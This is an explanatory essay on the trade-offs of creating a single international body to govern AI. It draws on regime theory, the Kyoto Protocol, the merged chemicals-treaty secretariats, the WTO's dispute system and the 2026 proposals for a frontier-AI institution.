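# The trade-offs of creating a single international body to govern a new technology

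## What it means to put one international body in charge of a technology

States govern some technologies together because none of them can manage the effects alone. Aircraft cross borders, nuclear material can end up in weapons, and refrigerants released in one country damage the ozone layer over all the others. Governments have put one organisation in charge of some of these problems. For others, they have signed many separate treaties and left the work to existing agencies. They now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 leaders from 20 countries asked the members of the United Nations (UN) to look into a new institution for it.

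Neither arrangement is clearly better. A single body may cost less to run and be harder for governments to ignore. It may also take ten years to set up, make decisions slowly, and have rules so strict that the states with the most advanced technology stay out. The balance depends a good deal on what "a single body" means, and people use the phrase for quite different things.

### Regimes, centralisation and fragmentation

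Political scientists use the word "regime" for the principles, rules and decision procedures that states expect each other to follow on an issue, a definition Stephen Krasner wrote in 1982. A regime is broader than an organisation. The trade regime, for example, includes treaties, bargaining habits and shared expectations about fair treatment, with the World Trade Organization (WTO) at its centre.

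A regime complex is a set of three or more regimes that overlap on one issue and affect each other. Internet governance is an example, with separate forums for technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses questions that cut across these areas but has no mandate to negotiate new agreements.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked what the history of international regimes suggests for AI. By centralisation they mean the degree to which a single institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of issues. Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Both are matters of degree, because some fragmentation always remains without a world government. Cihon, Maas and Kemp try to use the terms neutrally,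 since "decentralised" sounds like praise and "fragmented" like a complaint.

Trade governance is relatively centralised. Under the most-favoured-nation principle, a WTO member that lowers a tariff for one member must, with some exceptions, lower it for all of them. This principle applies across nearly the whole field of trade, though regional and bilateral agreements still exist alongside the WTO.

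Environmental governance is less centralised. Governments have concluded hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own members, meetings and reporting duties. The UN has an environment programme, but it has no binding authority over these treaties when they conflict. The best-known conflict concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol promoted chemicals whose emissions the climate treaties later aimed to reduce. Governments resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, nearly three decades after the original treaty.

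The HFC case also shows that the degree of centralisation depends on how broadly the issue is defined. Ozone alone has one main treaty and one set of meetings, while the environment as a whole has hundreds.

AI raises the same difficulty. Some critics argue that it is a collection of disparate technologies with different risks, so nobody could regulate it coherently as one thing. Cihon and colleagues take the objection seriously but don't find it decisive. Nobody can draw an exact line around "energy" or "environment" either, yet many countries have a ministry for each. A central body could also govern only part of the field. They mention dangerous uses, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, and inputs, such as large-scale computing hardware. Several of the proposals of late 2026 cover a different part, frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

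### Jobs that states can pool

An international body in charge of a technology could do one or more of five common jobs. States can give the body any one of these and leave the rest to national governments or other organisations.

Scientific assessment means collecting evidence and reporting what experts know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate but sets no emission limits. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has a similarly narrow task, which Secretary-General António Guterres described as giving all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Standard-setting means writing the rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards for aviation, but national authorities certify aircraft and license pilots.

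Verification means checking whether states or companies keep to the rules, and enforcement means responding when they don't. Often no single body does both. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. If the agency finds a breach, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. In trade, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can authorise a state that has won a dispute to raise tariffs against the loser, but the winning state has to impose them itself.

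The last job is sharing the benefits of a technology with states that lack it. The IAEA does some of this too, for instance by helping its members use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. For AI, this would mean sharing things like computing power, expertise and access to models.

These jobs require very different commitments from governments. A state gives up almost nothing by joining a scientific panel, but accepting verification means letting outsiders look at facilities it may regard as secret, and accepting enforcement means agreeing in advance to bear a penalty. So calls for "an IPCC for AI" and "an IAEA for AI" may have little in common, even though both propose a single international body.

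### The stages of a treaty

A body that can bind states is normally based on a treaty, and a treaty passes through several stages at which governments can delay it or drop out. The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, went through all of these stages.

1. Mandate: governments agree to negotiate, and on what. The parties to the UN climate convention did so in Berlin in 1995.
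2. Negotiation: delegates bargain until they adopt a text, in this case in December 1997.
3. Signature: a government declares its support. It doesn't have to carry out the treaty yet, though it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States signed in 1998.
4. Ratification: the state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The United States never did.
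5. Entry into force: the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it, usually once their number reaches an agreed minimum. Kyoto needed 55 states, and among them industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. With the United States out, the treaty had to wait for Russia. It took effect in February 2005.
6. Amendment: the members change the text, and the change typically binds only those that accept it. Kyoto's members agreed a second round of limits in 2012. That amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.
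7. Withdrawal: a member gives notice and leaves. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and was out a year later.

Cihon and colleagues write that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, though the second period was actually a little over seven years. On either count, most of the time passed after diplomats had finished the text. Kyoto imposed real costs on large economies, so it is an unusually hard case.

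States can create an international body through a UN General Assembly resolution, which needs no ratification. The UN's AI panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance were created this way in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). But such a resolution gives the body no power to bind anyone. States can also start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later protocols. The 1992 UN climate convention is one example, and the Kyoto Protocol was later added to it.

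### The framework of Cihon, Maas and Kemp

Other researchers had already proposed particular AI agencies or argued for looser arrangements. Cihon, Maas and Kemp instead searched the record of trade, environmental, health and arms agreements for effects that a central body tends to have whatever its exact form.

Two of these effects, efficiency and political power, favour centralisation. With a single body, states pay for one secretariat, send delegates to one set of meetings and report once. This matters most to poorer governments and civil society groups, which cannot send people everywhere. In AI, a single body also avoids the cost of every separate organisation hiring its own machine learning specialists. An institution that holds the rules and expertise for a whole field also has more influence over its member states and rival organisations. The main example is the WTO. Negotiators of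 environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

The disadvantages of a single body are slowness, brittleness and the "breadth versus depth dilemma." Central institutions take a long time to create. Negotiations tend to drag most when a few states have much larger stakes in a technology than the rest, or when companies know far more about it than governments do, and both are true of AI. During the talks, the leading actors can settle matters in practice by going ahead without an agreement.

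Brittleness is the tendency of an institution to fail or become useless, instead of adapting, when conditions change. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a central body, and its procedures may become fixed around the problem it started with. Because it handles so many issues, its failure also does more damage, whereas a patchwork of institutions fails completely only if all its parts fail together. A central body that survives but is ineffective can block a better arrangement.

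Breadth is how many states, and which ones, take part in an agreement. Depth is how far the agreement requires them to change what they would otherwise do. Every treaty has to trade one against the other, but the problem is more serious for a central body, because its main attraction is that it would have both. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows how seeking breadth can reduce depth. Its negotiators kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the American president could join without a vote in the Senate. This weakened the agreement for every country, and the United States later left anyway.

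The remaining two considerations can count for or against a central body. Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating an institution to get a preferred outcome. Rich states did this when they moved intellectual property in trade out of a UN body sympathetic to developing countries and eventually into the WTO. Campaigners against landmines also did it when they gave up on a deadlocked forum and won a ban in a new one. A central body might make both kinds of move harder, and whether that is good depends on who wants to leave a forum and what they are trying to avoid.

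A single international body can keep policies from contradicting each other. Separate institutions sometimes coordinate their rules without one, and may try out more ideas in the process. The WTO grew out of a looser collection of trade agreements, but this took decades, with a lot of inaction and forum shopping (choosing whichever institution is most favorable) in between.

These effects are more useful as questions to ask about a proposal than as findings. The paper supports each one with a few episodes chosen to illustrate it, so it does not show how often central bodies turn out slow, or how much harm brittleness does when it occurs. The effects are also linked. The authority that makes a body influential also makes its capture by an industry more harmful, and the wide membership that gives it legitimacy makes it slower to set up.

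Cihon and colleagues themselves raise what is probably the most serious doubt. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American support, and may only have formalized power that the United States already had. If so, their success is weak evidence of what a similar body could do without such a backer. Cihon and colleagues concede that the obstacle for AI may be geopolitical, in which case a new central body would only add complexity.

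They therefore advised caution. A well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Since they expected the patchwork to last for some time, they suggested monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies try to work together, and whether anyone fills the gaps. A peer-reviewed journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, reaches the same conclusions and applies the framework to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

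The paper's framework has held up better than its account of AI institutions, which is now out of date. In early 2020 a leading proposal was an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, from Canada and France. The United States had blocked it at the G7 group of large democracies, and negotiators had taken it to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. UN agencies were only starting to work on AI. Since then UNESCO has issued a recommendation on AI ethics, which *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the first widely adopted global standard in that area. The UN has set up its panel and dialogue, and China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization.

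### Why the question is live

AI has gone from a marginal topic in diplomacy to a fairly central one. At the yearly gathering of leaders at the UN General Assembly, three leaders raised concerns about AI in 2017 and 135 did in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). International meetings on AI have multiplied too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists gatherings of the G7, the UN and the UN's telecommunication agency within roughly six weeks of that summer, while China prepared to host its own. On 23 September, the heads of major AI companies also appealed to the UN to regulate the technology they were building, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

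Two days before that appeal, a group of governments had raised the idea of a single body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

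Some press coverage went further than the statement. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". The statement doesn't use the word "binding". It does use "mandatory", but to describe the testing in the companies' protocols, and the signatories don't say who would make it mandatory. They ask states only to explore the idea of the institution, and they mention no treaty or penalties.

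Of the five jobs, the institution would take on standard-setting and some part of verification, but not enforcement. Its part in verification is unclear because the word "enable" could describe a body with its own inspectors or one that only writes the methods that national testers use. It also isn't clear that the sponsors have settled on one body. In the Finnish-language press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb speaks of international bodies in the plural.

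The statement originally had 22 signatories. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the others came from 19 more countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for others to join, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a small number of companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, are in a position to slow AI down. Most of those governments had not signed, so the absences matter more than the length of the list.

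Singapore has also suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Britain wants to broker a global agreement during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and Guterres has asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Paris Call of 9 November is smaller and includes companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which will build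 on existing frameworks, but they propose no new body. The two published versions of the call differ: Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits it.

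## How a single body saves money and expert time

Cost is the most practical argument for a single body. States pay annual dues to each organisation they join. These dues cover its secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings, prepare documents and keep the accounts. States also pay for their own delegates and for the officials who report on what the state has done at home.

For a state that belongs to *n* forums, the yearly cost is:

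C = (dues₁ + delegates₁ + reporting₁) + … + (duesₙ + delegatesₙ + reportingₙ)

States do not bear these costs equally. UN bodies usually set dues according to national income, so a poor country pays very little and a few rich ones pay most of the budget. But even the smallest country needs staff to attend the meetings and write the report. A merger that only cuts the secretariat's budget therefore mainly helps the rich members. Small states gain if the merger leaves them with fewer meetings to attend or reports to write.

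States can also pool technical staff. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, and AI companies usually pay them far more than governments do. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that states detect AI incidents and share information about them internationally, so that each country doesn't have to build its own monitoring system. Similarly, one team could test a model for many governments.

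The drawback is that nobody checks that team's work. Suppose a team has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Two teams working independently would both miss it only one time in 25, for twice the money. The benefit shrinks if they use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a similar case for several centres of effort in AI governance. Duplication seems worth paying for in safety testing, but much less so in payroll or conference booking.

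Moving work to a new body can also waste existing expertise. Cihon and colleagues, citing a 2000 commentary by the development scholar Calestous Juma, warn that centralisation can shift discussions away from experienced bodies, and that the move itself is expensive. The International Civil Aviation Organization has expertise in aircraft, for example, and the World Health Organization in medicine. A new AI agency would have to hire people with that knowledge or keep asking those organizations for it.

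### A ministry with four specialists

Suppose a small country's ministry has four AI specialists, and each international forum takes up half of one specialist's time in reading drafts, consulting other ministries, travelling and reporting. If there are ten forums, the ministry can cover only eight. If a single body did the work of all ten and took up two specialists' time, the ministry could take part in everything and still have two specialists free for domestic policy work.

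This result depends heavily on the figure of two staff-years. Suppose each forum takes *f* staff-years of overhead, such as travel and procedure, and *v* staff-years of substance, which is the study of the proposals themselves. Ten separate forums take 10(*f* + *v*). A single body with the same agenda takes *f* + 10*v*, because a merger removes the repeated overhead but leaves the substance. In the example, *f* works out to one-third and *v* to one-sixth, so two-thirds of the work in each forum is overhead. If overhead were only a fifth of that work, the single body would take 4.1 staff-years, and the ministry would still be slightly short of people. A merger saves the most when the separate forums were repeating the same work.

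Counting staff-years also leaves out timing. Large bodies often hold several sessions at once, and a delegation of four cannot attend six simultaneous sessions. Small delegations to the UN climate talks have had this problem for decades. Klock and Castro (2022) used participant lists from 1995 to 2019 to study whether smaller and poorer countries try to make up for it by adding delegates from outside government, sending more experienced negotiators, or keeping a coherent team whose members can each follow a different topic.

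Very large meetings also create their own problems. According to ecbi (2026), an initiative that supports climate negotiators from developing countries, the climate conferences have become so big that poorer states are increasingly unable to host them, and the crowds make informal bargaining harder. A shorter agenda is an obvious remedy, but delegations may disagree about which items matter. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet, reported that developed countries pushed for a shorter agenda in the name of efficiency. Developing countries resisted, and were largely suspicious of how richer countries would use the "streamlining".

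### Treaty congestion

Environmental lawyers call the overload from too many agreements "treaty congestion". In a 1999 law review article, Hicks counted about three dozen multilateral environmental agreements in 1972, 139 treaties on a UN register in 1989, and more than 900 legal instruments by the late 1990s. These numbers overstate the growth, because the last figure includes non-binding agreements and agreements only partly about the environment.

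Anton (2012), in *'Treaty Congestion' in International Environmental Law*, argues that the number of legal instruments may have made them harder to carry out, and points to a lack of coordination and capacity. Daniel Esty and Maria Ivanova (2002), cited by Cihon and colleagues, listed the costs as travel to different forums, monitoring and reporting for a range of bodies, and duplicated effort by secretariats. They thought these costs burdened rich and poor countries alike. A book from IISD, an environmental think tank, adds that maintaining the whole system distracts from improving the environment.

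A merger can help with coordination and travel, but it does much less for capacity. A country that joins a treaty on toxic chemicals needs laboratories, inspectors, and customs officers who can recognise a banned shipment, however many secretariats there are. There may also be good reasons to keep treaties apart. *Whither MEAs?*, a paper on trade and the environment, argues that an organisation's design should follow from the problem it deals with, which would count against merging treaties just because they are all "environmental".

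### The merger of the chemicals secretariats

Three treaties on dangerous chemicals provide a rough before-and-after test. The Basel Convention controls the movement of hazardous waste across borders. The Rotterdam Convention lets countries decide whether to accept imports of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides. The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts pollutants that persist in the environment. All three had secretariats in Geneva with largely separate managers and support staff, and the Rotterdam Convention had a second office in Rome, at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

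*Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026) recounts how joining the Geneva offices took about ten years. The governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) encouraged closer cooperation in 2002. A working group of 45 government representatives met three times in 2007 and 2008, and the members of all three treaties approved a joint head at a meeting in Bali in February 2010. The merged secretariat began work in early 2012. The treaties stayed legally separate, and each kept its own conference of the parties, where member states make decisions. Members also insisted that the reorganisation be cost-neutral, so the secretariats mostly shared existing posts instead of cutting them.

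*Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (Risby and Amador, 2013), an official evaluation commissioned by UNEP and FAO, reports that the secretariat estimated savings of $2.28 million to $2.55 million for 2012 and 2013. The secretariat said it had cut two senior posts, given up a floor of offices, reduced travel, rented fewer printers, frozen hiring, and planned to hold the three conferences back to back. Some of these savings have little to do with the merger, since three separate secretariats could also have frozen hiring.

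Risby and Amador could not verify the total because the secretariat gave them no baseline, which a before-and-after test needs. Mexico had already asked for a comparison of what the old and new structures cost.

Even at face value, the savings were small. The treaties had roughly 180 members, so an equal split would have given each state about $7,000 a year. Members had instead decided to spend the savings on helping countries carry out the treaties. Some of the people Risby and Amador interviewed doubted this would make much difference, given that the joint work plan cost about $12 million over the same two years.

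There were other complaints:

- Some governments objected to the cost of four new senior posts for branch heads.
- Critics said the next round of conferences would have been cheaper in Rome, where FAO's facilities were free.
- The restructuring took up staff time and delayed other work. The members had wanted a shared online information exchange since 2009, and it still didn't exist.
- The new structure left out the Rome office. Risby and Amador urged the secretariat to make more use of FAO's field experience with chemicals, which is close to Juma's worry about experienced bodies.

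The secretariat clearly gained, since it could send one official to a workshop instead of three. The benefit to member states is harder to judge. In a survey of developing countries and former communist economies, 27% of respondents saw a slight improvement in their administrative burden and another 27% saw an improvement. But the most concrete saving for a small ministry, less national reporting, had "yet to materialise". Basel members still reported every year and Stockholm members every four years, and work on simplifying this was behind schedule. Risby and Amador also found no evidence that countries had become more efficient at carrying out the treaties.

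The first reviewers stressed that it was too early to judge the merged secretariat, which was only about half a year old when their review period ended. Their phone interviews and questionnaire also covered too few developing countries. A consultancy carried out a second review in 2016, with 100 interviews and about 150 survey responses, according to the BRS Secretariat's *2017 Review of arrangements*. Boljkovac and colleagues summarise the organisational benefits as clear but mostly incremental and managerial.

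Boljkovac and colleagues are more enthusiastic and want the UN's biodiversity treaties to do the same. They say that coordinated meetings and documents particularly helped small delegations, but they give no figures. *Experimenting with TripleCOPs* (Allan, Downie and Templeton, 2018) studied the joint conferences, where some sessions run one after another and some at the same time. It found that countries with large delegations had several advantages. Developing countries could use a strong negotiating position in one treaty to press their concerns in another, but the format also created new opportunities for obstruction.

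These accounts are compatible, because a small state may save two airfares and still miss half of the sessions. Governments seem to find the format at least tolerable, since the three conferences still met together in spring 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025).

The merger supports the claim that a single secretariat can cost less to run than separate ones, though nobody has established by how much. It gives much weaker support to the claim that small states can take part more fully. It was also a fairly mild form of centralisation, because the three treaties kept their separate rules and most of their separate reporting. A body with one treaty and one reporting system could save its members more, but governments would have to agree on that treaty first.

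### The states missing from AI initiatives

The best-known figures on participation in AI governance come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The advisory body, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, looked at seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

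Seven countries took part in all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. The gap was strongly regional:

| UN regional group | States in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
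| Africa | 48 of 54 |

Many of the 118 countries were probably absent because nobody had invited them, so the count doesn't really show treaty congestion, in which small states can't keep up with so many forums. Only G7 members could issue the G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have taken part in every initiative. Several of the other initiatives also began among limited groups of states. The advisory body left UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions out of its count, though these were open to far more countries. When the UN held an open dialogue on AI in July 2026, 163 delegations came.

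So the count is better evidence of exclusion than of the money and expert time that participation takes. A universal body would fix the exclusion, but so would inviting more states to the existing groups. Once the missing states joined, they would face the staffing problem for the first time.

More recent figures are less complete. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The index covers different countries and documents than the earlier figures, so it can't show whether participation has risen since 2024. The Council of Europe's convention remains regionally uneven. Gomez et al. (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that eleven states from outside the organisation helped negotiate it.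 Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members, with none from Africa or South or Southeast Asia.

Other initiatives have drawn in more of the missing states. China's group on building AI capacity attracted around 100 countries, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 later reached 91 signatories, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration Grows to 91 Signatories with 3 New Nations* (2026), though that count includes international organisations as well as countries. The number of states that take part in no initiative has probably fallen since 2024. But each new initiative adds meetings, and South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) argues that the proliferation of high-level AI events has helped push aside many developing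 countries' priorities.

Governments can reduce some of the duplication without merging anything. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which some participants said that reconciling overlapping obligations is hardest on small organisations and public bodies. One suggestion was to publish maps between the main frameworks, so that a company following one could see that it already met most of the others. Governments could map the reports they owe to international bodies in the same way. That would reduce the reporting term in the cost formula without a new treaty, but the ministry with four specialists would still have ten forums to attend.

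## How a single body gains authority over states

A ministry that can staff only eight of ten forums will drop the two it can most safely ignore. Few governments would drop the WTO, whereas many environmental bodies struggle to get attention for treaties that are legally just as binding. This is partly because the WTO handles so much in one place.

A single body's authority over states starts with being the recognised venue for their disputes. If two states disagree about a tariff, both know the case will go to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and they can roughly predict the outcome from past rulings. In other fields, states may also disagree about the venue. When Chile and the European Union (EU) had a dispute over swordfish, the EU went to the WTO and Chile went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

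When a body can back its rules with penalties, those rules also take priority in practice. International law doesn't rank trade treaties above environmental ones. If two treaties conflict, the later one usually prevails, but only between states that have joined both. Eckersley (2003) argues in *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that trade rules tend to prevail anyway. Environmental negotiators have to show that their treaties fit WTO rules, while trade negotiators have no matching duty.

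When one body covers many subjects, states can trade concessions across them. In the talks that created the WTO, developing countries accepted stricter patent rules partly in return for better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods. The agreements came as a package, so a government that disliked one part had to accept it or give up the rest.

Information can also help a body gain authority. When Eckersley wrote, WTO officials could attend environmental treaty meetings just by expressing an interest, but WTO members regularly kept environmental secretariats out of WTO meetings. Cihon and colleagues think expertise could be a particular source of influence in AI, because a central body could use its forecasts to inform policy across the field.

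All of this gives states more to lose by staying outside. *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the WTO* (Millimet and Roy, 2014) cites research showing that countries joining the WTO after 1994 had to open their markets further than older members had. They still joined, and the WTO now has 166 members.

### Equal treatment and binding rulings

Besides treating all other members alike under the most-favoured-nation principle, a WTO member must treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. It can be difficult to decide which goods are similar. Trade panels traditionally looked at the product itself and ignored how it was made. In the early 1990s the United States banned Mexican tuna because the fishing methods killed many dolphins. A panel found that the ban broke the rules, since tuna was the same product however it was caught.

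That panel worked under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. GATT let a defendant block the proceedings, and the members never adopted the tuna ruling. The United States itself pushed to remove this veto when governments designed the WTO, which opened in 1995.

Brazil is using the newer procedure against American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its exports. The two governments failed to settle in consultations in September 2026. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A defendant can block a panel request only once, so if Brazil asks again, the members must set up the panel unless all of them, Brazil included, agree not to. The same reversed consensus rule applies when they adopt the final ruling. If the dispute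 ends in authorised retaliation, an arbitrator can limit the winner's tariff increase to roughly the harm it has suffered.

Few other international bodies have anything like this. Most environmental treaties rely on reporting, advice and money to get states to comply.

### The chilling effect on environmental treaties

The WTO can influence agreements it has no part in writing. Eckersley (2004) concluded in *The Big Chill* that WTO rules limit environmental treaties, mostly in subtle ways. In what is called the "chilling effect", negotiators leave out trade restrictions, or governments apply them timidly, because another state might bring a WTO case.

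Eckersley's best evidence is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. The talks collapsed in February 1999 over how the draft related to WTO rules. Delegates finished the treaty a year later, but Eckersley thinks its trade restrictions are weaker than they would have been without the WTO. A UN official told her that several countries kept citing WTO rules as a reason not to go further. But the main opponents of tight restrictions were big exporters of farm and biotechnology products, such as the United States, Canada and Argentina. They would have opposed the restrictions anyway, so the WTO may only have given them a better argument.

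In the late 1990s four Asian countries challenged an American ban on shrimp caught without devices that let sea turtles escape. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, accepted that protecting an endangered species could justify a trade restriction. But it found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, for instance by giving Caribbean countries longer to comply. The United States changed how it applied the law and won a further ruling in 2001.

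Some commentators thought this had solved the problem. Eckersley disagreed, partly because a state that stays out of an environmental treaty can still challenge trade measures taken under it. A WTO panel's 2006 ruling against the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops gave her some support. The panel held that it did not have to take the Cartagena Protocol into account because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

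Millimet and Roy tested whether WTO membership makes countries less likely to join environmental agreements, using data on about 200 countries from 1960 to 2001. In the raw data, members of the WTO or GATT were 19 percentage points more likely than other countries to sign at least one new environmental agreement in a given year. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of membership, because outward-looking governments tend to join both kinds of treaty.

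Millimet and Roy therefore calculated the range of effects that fit the data under fairly weak assumptions about which countries join the WTO. For all countries, the effect on signing ranged from a fall of 40 points to a rise of 16, so there may be no effect. For countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, they found a fall of between 2.5 and 29 points from 1995 to 2001. That result holds only if they recorded every country's membership correctly. A broader measure, which also counts ratification and entry into force, gave a negative effect even with errors in up to 5% of cases.

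This is a decent test of whether countries join treaties, but Eckersley's complaint is mostly about what negotiators leave out of them. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* comes closer to testing that. It examined 2,097 agreements from 1945 to 2015 and found trade provisions in 61% of them, a share that stayed fairly constant over time. If fear of the WTO had been strong, the share would probably have dropped after 1995. But the count mixes provisions that restrict trade with those that encourage it, and about three-quarters of the agreements with trade provisions have only two parties, so the overall share could easily hide a deterrent effect on large treaties.

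Negotiators have not given up on trade restrictions. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* lists several treaties from after 1995 that contain them, including the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury. The United States, a non-member of the Basel Convention, has never used the WTO to challenge the convention's ban on trading hazardous waste with non-members. The lack of such challenges could mean that states respect environmental treaties, or that cautious negotiators left nothing worth challenging.

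Cihon and colleagues treat the chilling effect as established. It probably weakened the biosafety treaty, and it may have discouraged poorer countries from joining environmental agreements. Nobody seems to have measured how much it has weakened environmental treaties.

### How one member stopped the appeals

The Appellate Body should have seven members, who can each serve up to two four-year terms. Three of them hear each appeal. WTO members fill vacancies by consensus, so one objection can leave a seat empty.

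In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, and it then blocked later appointments too. The body shrank as members' terms ended, and since 10 December 2019 it has had too few members to hear a case. Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, stresses that the blockade began under President Obama and continued under Presidents Trump and Biden.

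The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body went beyond interpreting the agreements and created obligations nobody had negotiated. The United States says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also objected to how long appeals took.

Because the WTO's appeals body has no members, governments can also block panel rulings. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal and the case never ends. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Pelc reports 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States. Brazil could win its current case and have the ruling blocked in the same way.

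Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a little-used article in the WTO's dispute rules that lets two governments agree to binding arbitration. In 2020, 16 members promised to use that article for appeals among themselves. The awards bind both sides without a vote by the other WTO members, so the United States can't block them. Arbitrators work under deadlines and word limits, partly in response to American criticism. The parties draw them at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the MPIA reached 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

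The MPIA had ruled on only one case when Pelc studied it, so he looked for signs of deterrence. Participants seemed to impose fewer harmful trade measures on each other than on outsiders, and the difference grew over time. This evidence is encouraging but early, and countries that join a court may already be on better terms. Pelc also found that countries mostly joined because other members had trade measures they could challenge. By that standard, the United States had little to gain from stronger enforcement, which may explain its lack of interest in reform.

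Reform is moving slowly. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. Separate talks on the dispute system have included information sessions on topics such as alternatives to litigation and whether to make panel rulings final. Members had agreed in September that they first needed to relearn the system's history, as Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) recounts.

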